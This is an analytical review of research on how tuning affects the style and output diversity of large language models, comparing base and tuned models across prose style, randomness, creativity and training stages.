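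The scores are in standard errors, and with 500 texts a standard error is only about 1/22 of a standard deviation. A score of 22 on one dimension therefore means that a model's texts shifted by about one standard deviation of the differences within human texts. This is a large shift, but not 22 times the normal variation.

The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was closest to people. Its average shift was about the same size as the shift between the two parts of the human texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, was also close to people, especially on reliance on the situation, where most of the other models moved strongly towards explicit reference, but it still differed significantly from people on three of the six dimensions.

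Most models' texts were more informational, more explicit and less abstract than the human ones. Biber's abstract dimension includes passives, so the drop in abstraction fits GPT-4o's low rate of passives in the earlier study. In narration and signs of composing on the spot, the models' texts differed little from the human texts. One of the human texts was a memoir about the writer's habit of answering "Hope so!" to everything. Llama's base model continued it in the same plain, reflective voice, while GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

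Some of the measured distance may come from outputs that did not continue the text as intended. Without an instruction to continue, tuned models tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it. Even with the instruction, the tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and its outputs for those clustered around −30 on the involved dimension. Official documents, the most informational register in Biber's data, average about −18.

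A good score for average style is also weak evidence of variety. Milička and colleagues acknowledge that unusually uniform texts would fail to imitate people. They plotted individual texts, but their overall distance does not measure uniformity.

### The assistant prompt, temperature and Czech

A tuned model can write in quite different styles under different instructions. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with their short request to continue the text and once with the long, leaked system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) that OpenAI used for ChatGPT in November 2023. The long prompt shifted the style of nearly all kinds of text by a similar, large amount. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with the short prompt, and it fell to the bottom of the English ranking.

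Training cannot explain that difference, because the model was the same, though it probably explains why a description of a helpful assistant brings out this style at all. The request to continue the text also came at a different point in each run. In a companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček report that they had to put the request after the text in the ChatGPT version, because the model often refused or wrote too little when the request came first.

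Temperature had no systematic effect on style. Most models had similar profiles at 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1, where it samples from the model's own probabilities. Temperature could still affect variety, since a higher setting can produce more varied stories that all use nouns just as heavily. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a tuned model that continues raw text without a chat format, which did very well at 1 but came second to last at 0.

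The models did much worse in Czech. Milička and colleagues repeated the test with 676 Czech texts and eight dimensions that linguists had derived for that language. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a distance of nearly 40, only slightly less than the worst models' distances in English. The Czech test used more texts and dimensions, which would make its distances about a third larger even if the models differed from people equally in both languages, but that is not enough to explain a gap of this size. Some models also differed significantly from people on all eight Czech dimensions, while no model did so on all six English ones.

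The Czech results don't show how tuning affects prose, because davinci-002 and both versions of Llama 3.1 failed to produce usable Czech. The base models tended to repeat fragments or switch to English. The finding that base models write more like people is therefore based only on English text.

### Grammar and variety in news reports

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) measured variety directly in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* by comparing the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and the first three words of each opening. The older models were base models from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families, all released before October 2023. The newer, tuned models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and a later Mistral. The human paragraphs came from late 2023 to early 2024 and from spring 2025.

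The researchers analysed each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed computer grammar written by linguists. For each text collection, they counted how often each sentence construction occurred and calculated the entropy of the counts, which is high when a writer uses many constructions fairly evenly. They did the same for "lexical types", very fine word classes such as verbs that need two complements, one of them a noun. Lexical variety in this study therefore means variety in the grammatical kinds of words, not vocabulary size.

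People used the widest range of sentence constructions, followed by the older base models and then the newer tuned models. In lexical types, however, the 2023 base models were more varied than people, and the tuned models were less varied than both. The *Times* hardly changed between the two periods.

The base models showed more variety than people, but more variety does not always make writing more human-like. Personal pronouns such as "I", "you" and "we" were among the kinds of words that most distinguished the older models from the newer ones, and many of the examples come from quoted or conversational speech. A base model that drifts from a news report into an interview uses more kinds of words than a reporter would, but it does not imitate a news report any better.

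The newer models wrote sentences of more regular length. About a third of the human sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, as did 35 to 39 per cent of the older models' sentences, but only 1 to 4 per cent of those in the newer models' paragraphs. Sentence fragments fell from 10–13 per cent to 2 per cent. The tuned models' sentences averaged 26 to 30 tokens, compared with 22 for people.

Gude and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning caused the loss of variety, but their two groups of models differ in several other ways. The tuned models are newer, mostly come from different families and had more training data. They were also told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, without a title, while the base models continued a text. That instruction alone could remove many fragments. The closest match is between two versions of Mistral, both with 7 billion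 parameters. The share of short sentences fell from 38 to 4 per cent between them, but the model version and the prompt changed as well as the tuning.

The test may also have penalised models for not inventing details. A model given only a headline lacks facts a reporter would have, such as who resigned and when. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, and they suspect that developers had trained them not to make things up. A base model without this training can invent a senator, a quotation and a sum of money, which makes its grammar more varied and more like a newspaper's. If this is right, tuning did reduce variety here, but raters' preference for a bland style had little to do with it.

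### Four pairs without a significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion about tuning. Mahapatra had 13 models write 1,000 texts each from 15 essay prompts on topics such as remote work and renewable energy. A program counted 24 features, including headings, lists, punctuation marks and stock phrases. Mahapatra divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large sample of training text, then averaged the ratios. A score of 1 would mean that a model used the features as often, on average, as they appeared in its training data.

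Four of the base models had tuned counterparts. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if tuning had no effect.

| Model | Base score | Tuned score | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

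The score rose in three of the four pairs, once by a factor of 13, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not cause the "AI voice". But a test that does not detect a thirteenfold increase has very little power, so the lack of a significant result is not evidence that tuning has no effect.

This is probably because a few extreme features dominate the averages. The tuned OLMo used headings at about 2,100 times the rate in its training sample, and this one feature accounts for more than four-fifths of its score. Such a value raises both the average and the spread between features, which makes the average too uncertain to count as significant. The value is so extreme largely because headings were extremely rare in the sample that Mahapatra used as the baseline for OLMo. They were about 800 times as common in the sample used for most other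 models, so OLMo's rate would have been less than three times that baseline.

Treating each pair as a single observation does not help much, because there are only four pairs. Even if all four scores had risen, a test that counts rises and falls would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The score roughly tripled on average (using the geometric mean), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a halving to a seventeenfold increase, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one. The Mistral pair also compares different versions, 0.3 for the base model and 0.2 for the tuned model.

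One advantage of the study over the others is that it gave base and tuned models the same prompts. The Llama 3.1 8B base model departed from its baseline slightly more than the tuned version did. Mahapatra's explanation is that people mostly ask chat models for formal, explanatory text, which has more headings and lists than the average web page or book. Once a model has written one heading or list item, another becomes more likely. This plausibly explains part of the chatbot style, although Mahapatra did not test it directly. It cannot explain the results of Reinhart and colleagues, who had models continue fiction, blogs and speech and found that the tuned models differed from people much more than the base models did.

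### Different prompts for base and tuned models

In the continuation tests, base models did exactly the task they were trained for, while tuned models also had to follow an instruction, which was sometimes awkward. Milička and colleagues, for example, asked for at least 5,000 words, although the human texts they used for comparison had about 1,500. Part of the gap between base and tuned models could therefore come from the instruction or the chat format. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which was tuned but continued the raw text as a base model would, did well at a temperature of 1. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the same model did very poorly at a temperature of 0. A better test would give the same tuned model the same opening with and without the chat format.

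Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, raise a different objection to continuation tests. They argue that a model shown 500 words in the right style only has to continue the pattern, so the test mostly measures what the model learned in pretraining. They instead described a situation, such as a conversation between particular people on a particular topic, and left the model to work out the style. They compared whole distributions of Biber's features, so that a model with the right averages but too little variety would also score badly. As a baseline, they measured how much random samples of human texts differed from each other.

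The researchers tested seven open tuned models released in 2024 and 2025. All seven differed from people by more than this yardstick in conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. Which model came closest depended on the register, and larger models were not consistently better. Tuned models therefore write unnaturally even when they are not continuing somebody else's text. But the researchers left out base models, which do not reliably follow instructions, so their results cannot show what tuning contributed. Their story prompt also began the model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which may have encouraged it to write like an assistant.

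### Model text in the training data, and people who write like models

Gwern pointed out that chatbot text in a base model's training data can hide part of tuning's effect. The training data for davinci-002 ends in June 2021, so Milička and colleagues compare the model to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of fallout. Llama 3.1's data runs to December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

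The evidence that newer base models have picked up the chatbot style is mixed. davinci-002 did especially well on reliance on the situation, where newer models failed, but Llama 3.1's base model was closer to people overall. The Llama 3 base models also used participial clauses at almost exactly the human rate, which would be surprising if they had absorbed much of GPT-4o's style. Any contamination by 2023 did not hide the difference between base and tuned models, but it could do so in base models with later training data.

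Human writing has changed too. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured the month-by-month variation in complexity among about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer-science abstracts from 2018 onwards. The variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, it was already falling, and then fell faster.

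For the Reddit stories and the abstracts, a rise in text that software attributed to AI also predicted falls in variation, up to 20 months later for the stories and up to 5 months later for the abstracts. Twenty monthly delays are a lot to fit to a series of 83 months, so the Reddit result is less secure than its small p-value makes it look. The link was not significant for local news.

Sourati and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed nearly the same, but the variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent. This is good evidence that editing with tuned models makes people's writing more alike. Human copy-editors might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not test any.

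University students seem to have moved in the same direction. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,619 reports that students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the same assignment between 2021 and 2025. On Biber's features, the reports became more like text from GPT, Gemini and Claude models, especially in the first and last fifths, where students introduce and conclude. The reports also became more like articles by professional statisticians, so writing can move towards the models' style without moving away from good human writing.

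If people now write more like chatbots, comparing chatbots with recent human texts will make them look more human than they would have in 2021. This is a smaller problem for the studies by Milička and colleagues and by Nieth and colleagues, which used human texts from before ChatGPT. Gude and colleagues used recent articles, but the grammar of the *New York Times* stayed nearly constant from 2023 to 2025. How much human writing has changed evidently depends on who is writing, and a newspaper with professional editors is a safer baseline than student essays or Reddit stories.

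## Counting different answers to the same prompt

Most studies of prose collect one text per prompt, so they don't show whether the model would write much the same thing if asked again. Researchers who give released models the same prompt many times mostly find that tuning narrows the range of a model's answers. They disagree about how much users lose as a result, because many of a base model's extra answers are unusable.

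### Random numbers and guessing games

janus tested random numbers on a model whose training outsiders knew little about. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, took up the idea with open models. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's own chat model. The others came from the three successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe.

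Researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 7. The tuned models leaned towards 7 much more heavily, and Meta's chat model gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were about ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The larger models spread their answers less evenly than the smaller ones, whether tuned or not.

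When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, every model used the numbers more evenly, and three of the four tuned 70-billion-parameter models used them more evenly than their base model did. But the tuned models also avoided repeating a number, which evens out the counts without making the sequence random. A random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 usually has about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models also most often produced three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none.

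People also favour 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random, so in this test tuning made the models less varied but more like people in these two ways.

West and Potts also had the models play rock, paper, scissors and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. If a model gave rock a probability of 90 per cent, for example, the program played paper. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

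| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock, paper, scissors, 8B | 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu, after DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Meta's chat model | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base models did best in all four columns. In hide and seek, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by about 50 points and DPO lowered it by about 30 more, which suggests that both stages make a model more predictable. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, another pattern they share with people.

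### Original poems and pleasant poems

For a test closer to ordinary use, West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. They compared five poems per topic from each of three models: the base model, the full Tülu model and Meta's chat model. Paid raters judged the poems in pairs, with separate tasks for originality, pleasantness and overall preference, and West and Potts determined a winner for each topic and quality.

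The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Its winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of the tuned models' best-liked poems begins "Rich aroma fills the air". Raters preferred a base-model poem overall on one topic and a tuned model's poem on the other three. Their preferences correlated somewhat with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the raters who supply preference data have similar tastes, preference-tuning would push a model towards pleasant poems and do nothing to preserve originality.

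With only four topics, this evidence is suggestive at best. Ten of the fifteen poems in each contest came from the two tuned models, which seemed to share a style, so a base-model poem may have looked original partly because it differed from most of the others. The contest also picked single winners, so it did not measure how much the base model's five coffee poems differed from each other.

### Simulated populations

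Social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents need a particular kind of variety. Suppose we ask a hundred people twice which colour they associate with the word "obligation", and the answers vary widely. Each person might have a different but settled idea, in which case their two answers would be similar. Or they might all share the same vague idea, in which case one person's two answers would differ as much as answers from two different people. Counting the different answers cannot distinguish these cases.

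Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) used two sets of human data in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. In one, people had twice chosen, from 88 colours, the one they most associated with each of 199 words. The researchers measured the distance between each person's two colours and the typical distance between colours from different people. Their diversity score is the average gap between these distances, divided by the square root of 2. People scored 15.8.

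The other dataset came from questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model grouped people by their answers and estimated the probability that they held more than one concept of each thing. That probability averaged 43 per cent for animals and 69 per cent for American politicians.

Murthy and colleagues put the same questions to ten open models with 7 billion parameters each. They simulated different people by raising the temperature or by giving each person a race, gender, age, home town and job. No model came close to the human score for colours. On the similarity questions, only a few models without preference-tuning reached the human level. The models also generally failed to show more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

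The ten models formed five pairs, each with one preference-tuned model and one model without preference-tuning. Preference-tuning lowered the colour score by about 0.5 and the estimated probability of multiple concepts by about 8 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant, although the Gemma pair was an exception in some settings. A drop of 0.5 is small beside a human score of 15.8, so preference-tuning explains very little of the gap between these models and people on the colour task.

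The study also doesn't show how varied a base model's answers would be. Four of the five models without preference-tuning had already learned to follow instructions. The fifth, the base version of Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out. Some pairs of models differed in their fine-tuning data as well as in preference-tuning.

The simulated people were not very distinct either. Irrelevant or scrambled text before the question increased diversity more than the personal descriptions did. Raising the temperature had less effect than changing the prompt and often produced nonsense. A higher temperature could hardly have given the simulated people different settled ideas, because without descriptions they are all the same model answering the same prompt.

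### Counting only usable answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only answers that were both different and good, because a model that outputs random characters is varied but not creative. They compared base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with tuned versions from Meta and the Tülu project.

Their main test used 108 programming tasks. Each task described the input a program would receive but let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on every test input and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. The main measure, called effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

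Dividing by attempts matters a great deal. In a made-up example, two models each write ten programs. The less reliable model produces three that work, and each does something different. The more reliable model produces nine that work, but they do only five different things (three programs do one thing, two do another, two do a third, and the last two are unique).

| Measure | Less reliable model | More reliable model |
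|---|---|---|
| Different working programs, out of all attempts | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Different working programs, out of working programs | 3 of 3 (100%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Pairs of working programs that differ | 3 of 3 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |

The more reliable model scores higher when we divide by attempts and lower when we divide by working programs. The middle row is somewhat unfair to it, because repeats become more likely as the number of working programs grows. Shypula and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pairs when they looked only at valid programs, but the ranking in the example stays reversed.

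They found the same kind of reversal. Across all attempts, tuned models produced more effective diversity than base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning produced more than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Among valid programs only, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the supervised fine-tuned ones, but they still had more effective diversity overall because many more of their programs were valid.

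A program can't check whether a story is valid, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. They scored each pair by multiplying its dissimilarity by both stories' quality ratings. The table gives the average scores, out of 100, for four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, prompted without examples.

| Version | Quality | Dissimilarity | Quality-weighted diversity |
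|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Meta's chat model | 37 | 48 | 6.0 |

The full Tülu model's stories were much more alike than the base model's, but the full model scored nearly twice as high when the measure included quality. Its lead depends on how heavily the measure weights quality. Multiplying the average dissimilarity by the average quality once, instead of twice, gives both models about 22.5 out of 100. Weighting by the quality of both stories makes sense if a pair is useful only when both are good, but a reader who is happy to throw away bad stories might prefer a lighter weight.

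The results for stories are also less consistent than the overall conclusion suggests. Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 models scored below their base models in all six comparisons, but the judge gave the tuned models surprisingly low quality marks, so the prompts may not have suited them. Shypula and colleagues report a clear advantage for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning, but in their table of raw scores, the Tülu models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher in only four of nine comparisons. In a smaller test with ten other creative-writing prompts, the advantage was not statistically significant.

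The judge was a tuned model and may have favoured the polish that tuning produces. The programming results avoid this problem, so they are the stronger evidence that tuning gives users more distinct, usable answers for a given number of attempts. They are still consistent with the popular complaint that chatbots repeat themselves. That complaint is usually about readable answers, and preference-tuning did increase repetition among the valid programs.

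### Longer answers have more room to vary

Length also complicates these comparisons, because tuned models often write longer answers. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), Cheng, Tian and Xu measured uncertainty over whole answers as well as per token. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts in four kinds of task, using base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

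Tuning reduced uncertainty per token in every case. When writing stories, the base version of Gemma chose among the equivalent of 8.7 equally likely tokens at each step, and the tuned version among 2.2. But total uncertainty over a story rose by 29 per cent for Gemma, barely changed for Qwen and fell by 64 per cent for Llama.

Story length explains most of this disagreement. Dividing each model's total uncertainty by its average uncertainty per token gives the average length. After tuning, Gemma's stories grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens, so total uncertainty rose even though uncertainty per token fell. Llama's stories shrank from about 660 to 440 tokens. In maths, coding and sentence completion, total uncertainty fell for all three models.

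Gwern's objection to the early retest applies here too, because stories can differ in wording and still have the same plot. Cheng and colleagues therefore also used embeddings to compare the answers' meanings. At average length and per-token uncertainty, the tuned models' answers varied less in meaning than the base models'. However, a given increase in per-token uncertainty raised the variety of meaning almost three times as much in tuned models as in base models, on the scale of the statistical model. The choices that remain open after tuning seem to affect the content more, perhaps because much of the base models' randomness goes into drifting off the task.

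### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different companies repeat each other, so users whose model repeats itself may not get more variety by switching to another. The study compared answers within and between models using Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions from real users. In its best-known example, the models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters.

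Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They plotted the answers, applied several clustering methods and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. None of these checks supported a collapse into two clusters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. By that standard, almost any group of writers would look uniform, since two metaphors about time have more in common than a metaphor about time and a recipe for soup. They concluded that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some of the effect remained in their reanalysis, and they did not settle whether the hivemind is real.

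Human answers to the same prompts would make a better baseline. If a hundred people wrote metaphors about time, many would probably choose a river or a thief, and their answers would show whether a hundred from different models are unusually alike. Until somebody makes this comparison, the claim that rival models produce similar ideas is plausible but weakly supported.

### Telling the models apart

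The evidence that models differ in style is much stronger. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each answer. The classifier was highly accurate across many combinations of models. Shuffling the words in each answer hardly reduced its accuracy, so it must have relied largely on word choice rather than word order. For tuned models, even the first few tokens of an answer helped identify the model.

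Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set a harder test by asking models to hide their own style. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers who wrote very consistently. Each of six models received three reviews by one person and wrote a new one in the same style about a different kind of product. Software trained to recognise authors then measured the distance between the imitation and the originals. Two reviews by the same person are typically about 0.20 apart on this scale, and two by different people about 0.37.

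| Model | Average distance from the imitated author | Imitations that passed as the author's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

GPT 5.2 Pro, the sixth model, also had no successes. Most of the models wrote less like the person they were imitating than a randomly chosen reviewer would. Gemini's better score came largely from copying. Under each kind of prompt, its reviews contained around 700 sentences copied word for word from the examples, compared with 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own texts.

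On a t-SNE map of all the reviews, each model formed its own cluster, except that the two GPT models overlapped heavily and Gemini partly overlapped with the human reviews. Grok, made by xAI, was furthest from the human authors on average, but only because of the more detailed of two prompts, which told models not to copy. With the simpler prompt, its distance was 0.45, about the same as GPT 5.2's. Grok's and DeepSeek's reviews formed the two tightest clusters, but this is weak evidence of low variety because t-SNE can distort the size of clusters.

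A classifier that used only word frequencies correctly identified a review's source (one of the six models or a person) about 87 per cent of the time. Part of this accuracy may come from apostrophe style. Gupta and Ishihara's list of the most useful words contains "I've", "don't" and several other contractions twice, probably because some of the texts use straight apostrophes and others curly ones. Other clues were real differences in wording, such as Grok's frequent use of "Compared".

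Models can have recognisable styles and still share the same ideas. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes a linguist's comparison of hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse. The phrase "high blood sugar" appeared 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's. A classifier could identify the writer from such word choices, but "glucose" and "sugar" would score as nearly the same in a comparison of meaning.

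Uniformity within each model also makes a classifier more accurate. Suppose one model always begins its metaphor with "Time is a river" and another always begins with "Like a river, time". A classifier could tell them apart every time from the first word, although both express the same idea and neither varies its opening. If each model sometimes used the other's opening, the classifier would do worse. High accuracy therefore fits the complaint that each chatbot has one voice, but it is very weak evidence of how many different ideas the chatbots produce between them.

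## Controlled experiments: which training stage narrows the output

Researchers study what makes a chat model's answers alike by training several versions of one base model, measuring a model after each stage of training, or changing only the prompt. The earliest experiments pointed to preference-tuning as the cause. In later experiments, supervised fine-tuning sometimes narrowed the output even more, depending on which answers the model learned to imitate.

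### One reward model, two ways of using it

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between summaries. For RLHF, they trained the fine-tuned model further to score well on the reward model. For best-of-16 selection, they had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries of a post, without further training, and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. If variety fell under RLHF but not under best-of-16, the extra training would be a more likely cause than the raters' preferences.

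The researchers had both the fine-tuned model and the RLHF model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no clear difference.

They also compared summaries of different posts to see whether a model wrote in much the same way about everything. The RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the fine-tuned one. Best-of-16 was about as varied as the fine-tuned model, or more varied, in both wording and meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone cannot explain even this small loss. The single-post comparison, where RLHF reduced variety much more, did not include best-of-16.

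RLHF did improve quality. GPT-4, as judge, rated the RLHF summaries above the fine-tuned model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, a type of text neither model had trained on. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between diversity and generalisation, the ability to handle unfamiliar inputs. But the summarising models all lost about the same amount of quality when they moved from Reddit to news. RLHF generalised clearly better only in a separate test, on instructions with several steps that build on each other.

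In that second task, following instructions, early tests showed no meaningful difference in diversity between the RLHF and fine-tuned models. The researchers suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long answers. Another possible reason is that the fine-tuned model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, so it may already have had some of the narrowness the experiment was meant to detect.

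When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, both the quality of responses and their variety for a single prompt fell, although in theory a stronger penalty should have preserved more of the fine-tuned model's variety. This is another sign that real training can end up some way from the theoretical optimum.

The experiment did not include the base model, so it could not show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at every stage in a controlled series of models. They distinguished how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token from how much its finished answers differ. Gwern's objection to the early retest of janus's post rests on the same distinction. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the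 two kinds of diversity differently, which may be why later papers cite the work for opposite purposes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite it as attributing the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, while Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, cite it as evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone reduces diversity.

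### The same model after each stage

The developers of the open OLMo models publish a copy of each model after each stage of training, so anyone can measure which stage reduces the variety of the output. Two teams did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and got different answers.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had each model write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with each story continuing the first 20 tokens of a different human story. For both OLMo 2 and the earlier OLMo, DPO reduced diversity the most. The team also compared base and tuned versions of five models with the human stories. The tuned models' stories fell within the range of the human stories more often but covered less of that range, so individual stories could look more human even though the group as a whole was a worse match.

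Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found the largest drop in diversity at supervised fine-tuning. They collected ten short answers to each of 300 prompts and measured how well a separate base model could predict the last answer from the earlier ones. The more alike the answers are, the easier the last one is to predict. The diversity score is how unpredictable the last answer remains, multiplied by a measure of how plausible the answers are, so that random text does not score well. The table gives the average scores for the prompts with long enough answers.

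| Stage of OLMo 2 | General prompts | Prompts chosen to invite varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the total loss of diversity on the general prompts and a little under two-thirds on the other prompts. DPO accounts for most of the rest. The results list a p-value of 1.0 for the DPO drop on general prompts, but this must be a misprint, because the drop was consistent across 150 prompts and the text calls it significant.

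Differences in prompting could explain why the two tests disagree. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model a bare prompt and the tuned models a prompt in chat format, so their first step combines fine-tuning with a change of format. A base model with a bare prompt may also produce off-task text, which adds variety that few users would want. In the story test, the base model had an opening to continue.

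Another possibility is that supervised fine-tuning mainly standardises how answers begin. Its effect would then be large in answers of at most 100 tokens, as in the test by Khoriaty and colleagues, and much smaller in stories of up to 500 tokens whose first 20 tokens come from 50 different people. Neither team tested this explanation.

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They tested 13 versions of the newer Olmo 3, which also has 7 billion parameters. The 15 kinds of task ranged from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested questions. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers and used embeddings to measure how much their meanings differed. Olmo 3's developers trained three lines of models from the same base. The Think models reason at length before they answer, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO.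 The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same sequence of methods therefore removed variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the example answers. Think's came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. Further fine-tuning on the broader examples reduced the loss to 38 per cent, so supervised fine-tuning can also widen a model's output. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the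 examples differed in other ways too, such as the lack of reasoning traces in Instruct's.

The small effect of DPO in the Think line does not show that DPO is harmless, because DPO learns from differences between better and worse answers, and a model that has already narrowed produces answers that differ little. The two lines ended with almost the same diversity, although one lost nearly all of it in a single stage and the other over three stages.

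RL-Zero kept the base model's variety in stories, but it is not a test of training on people's preferences, because its rewards were mostly for things such as correct mathematics, working code and following instructions. It also changed some abilities very little, including story writing. A language model acting as judge preferred the RL-Zero stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97 per cent for Think and Instruct.

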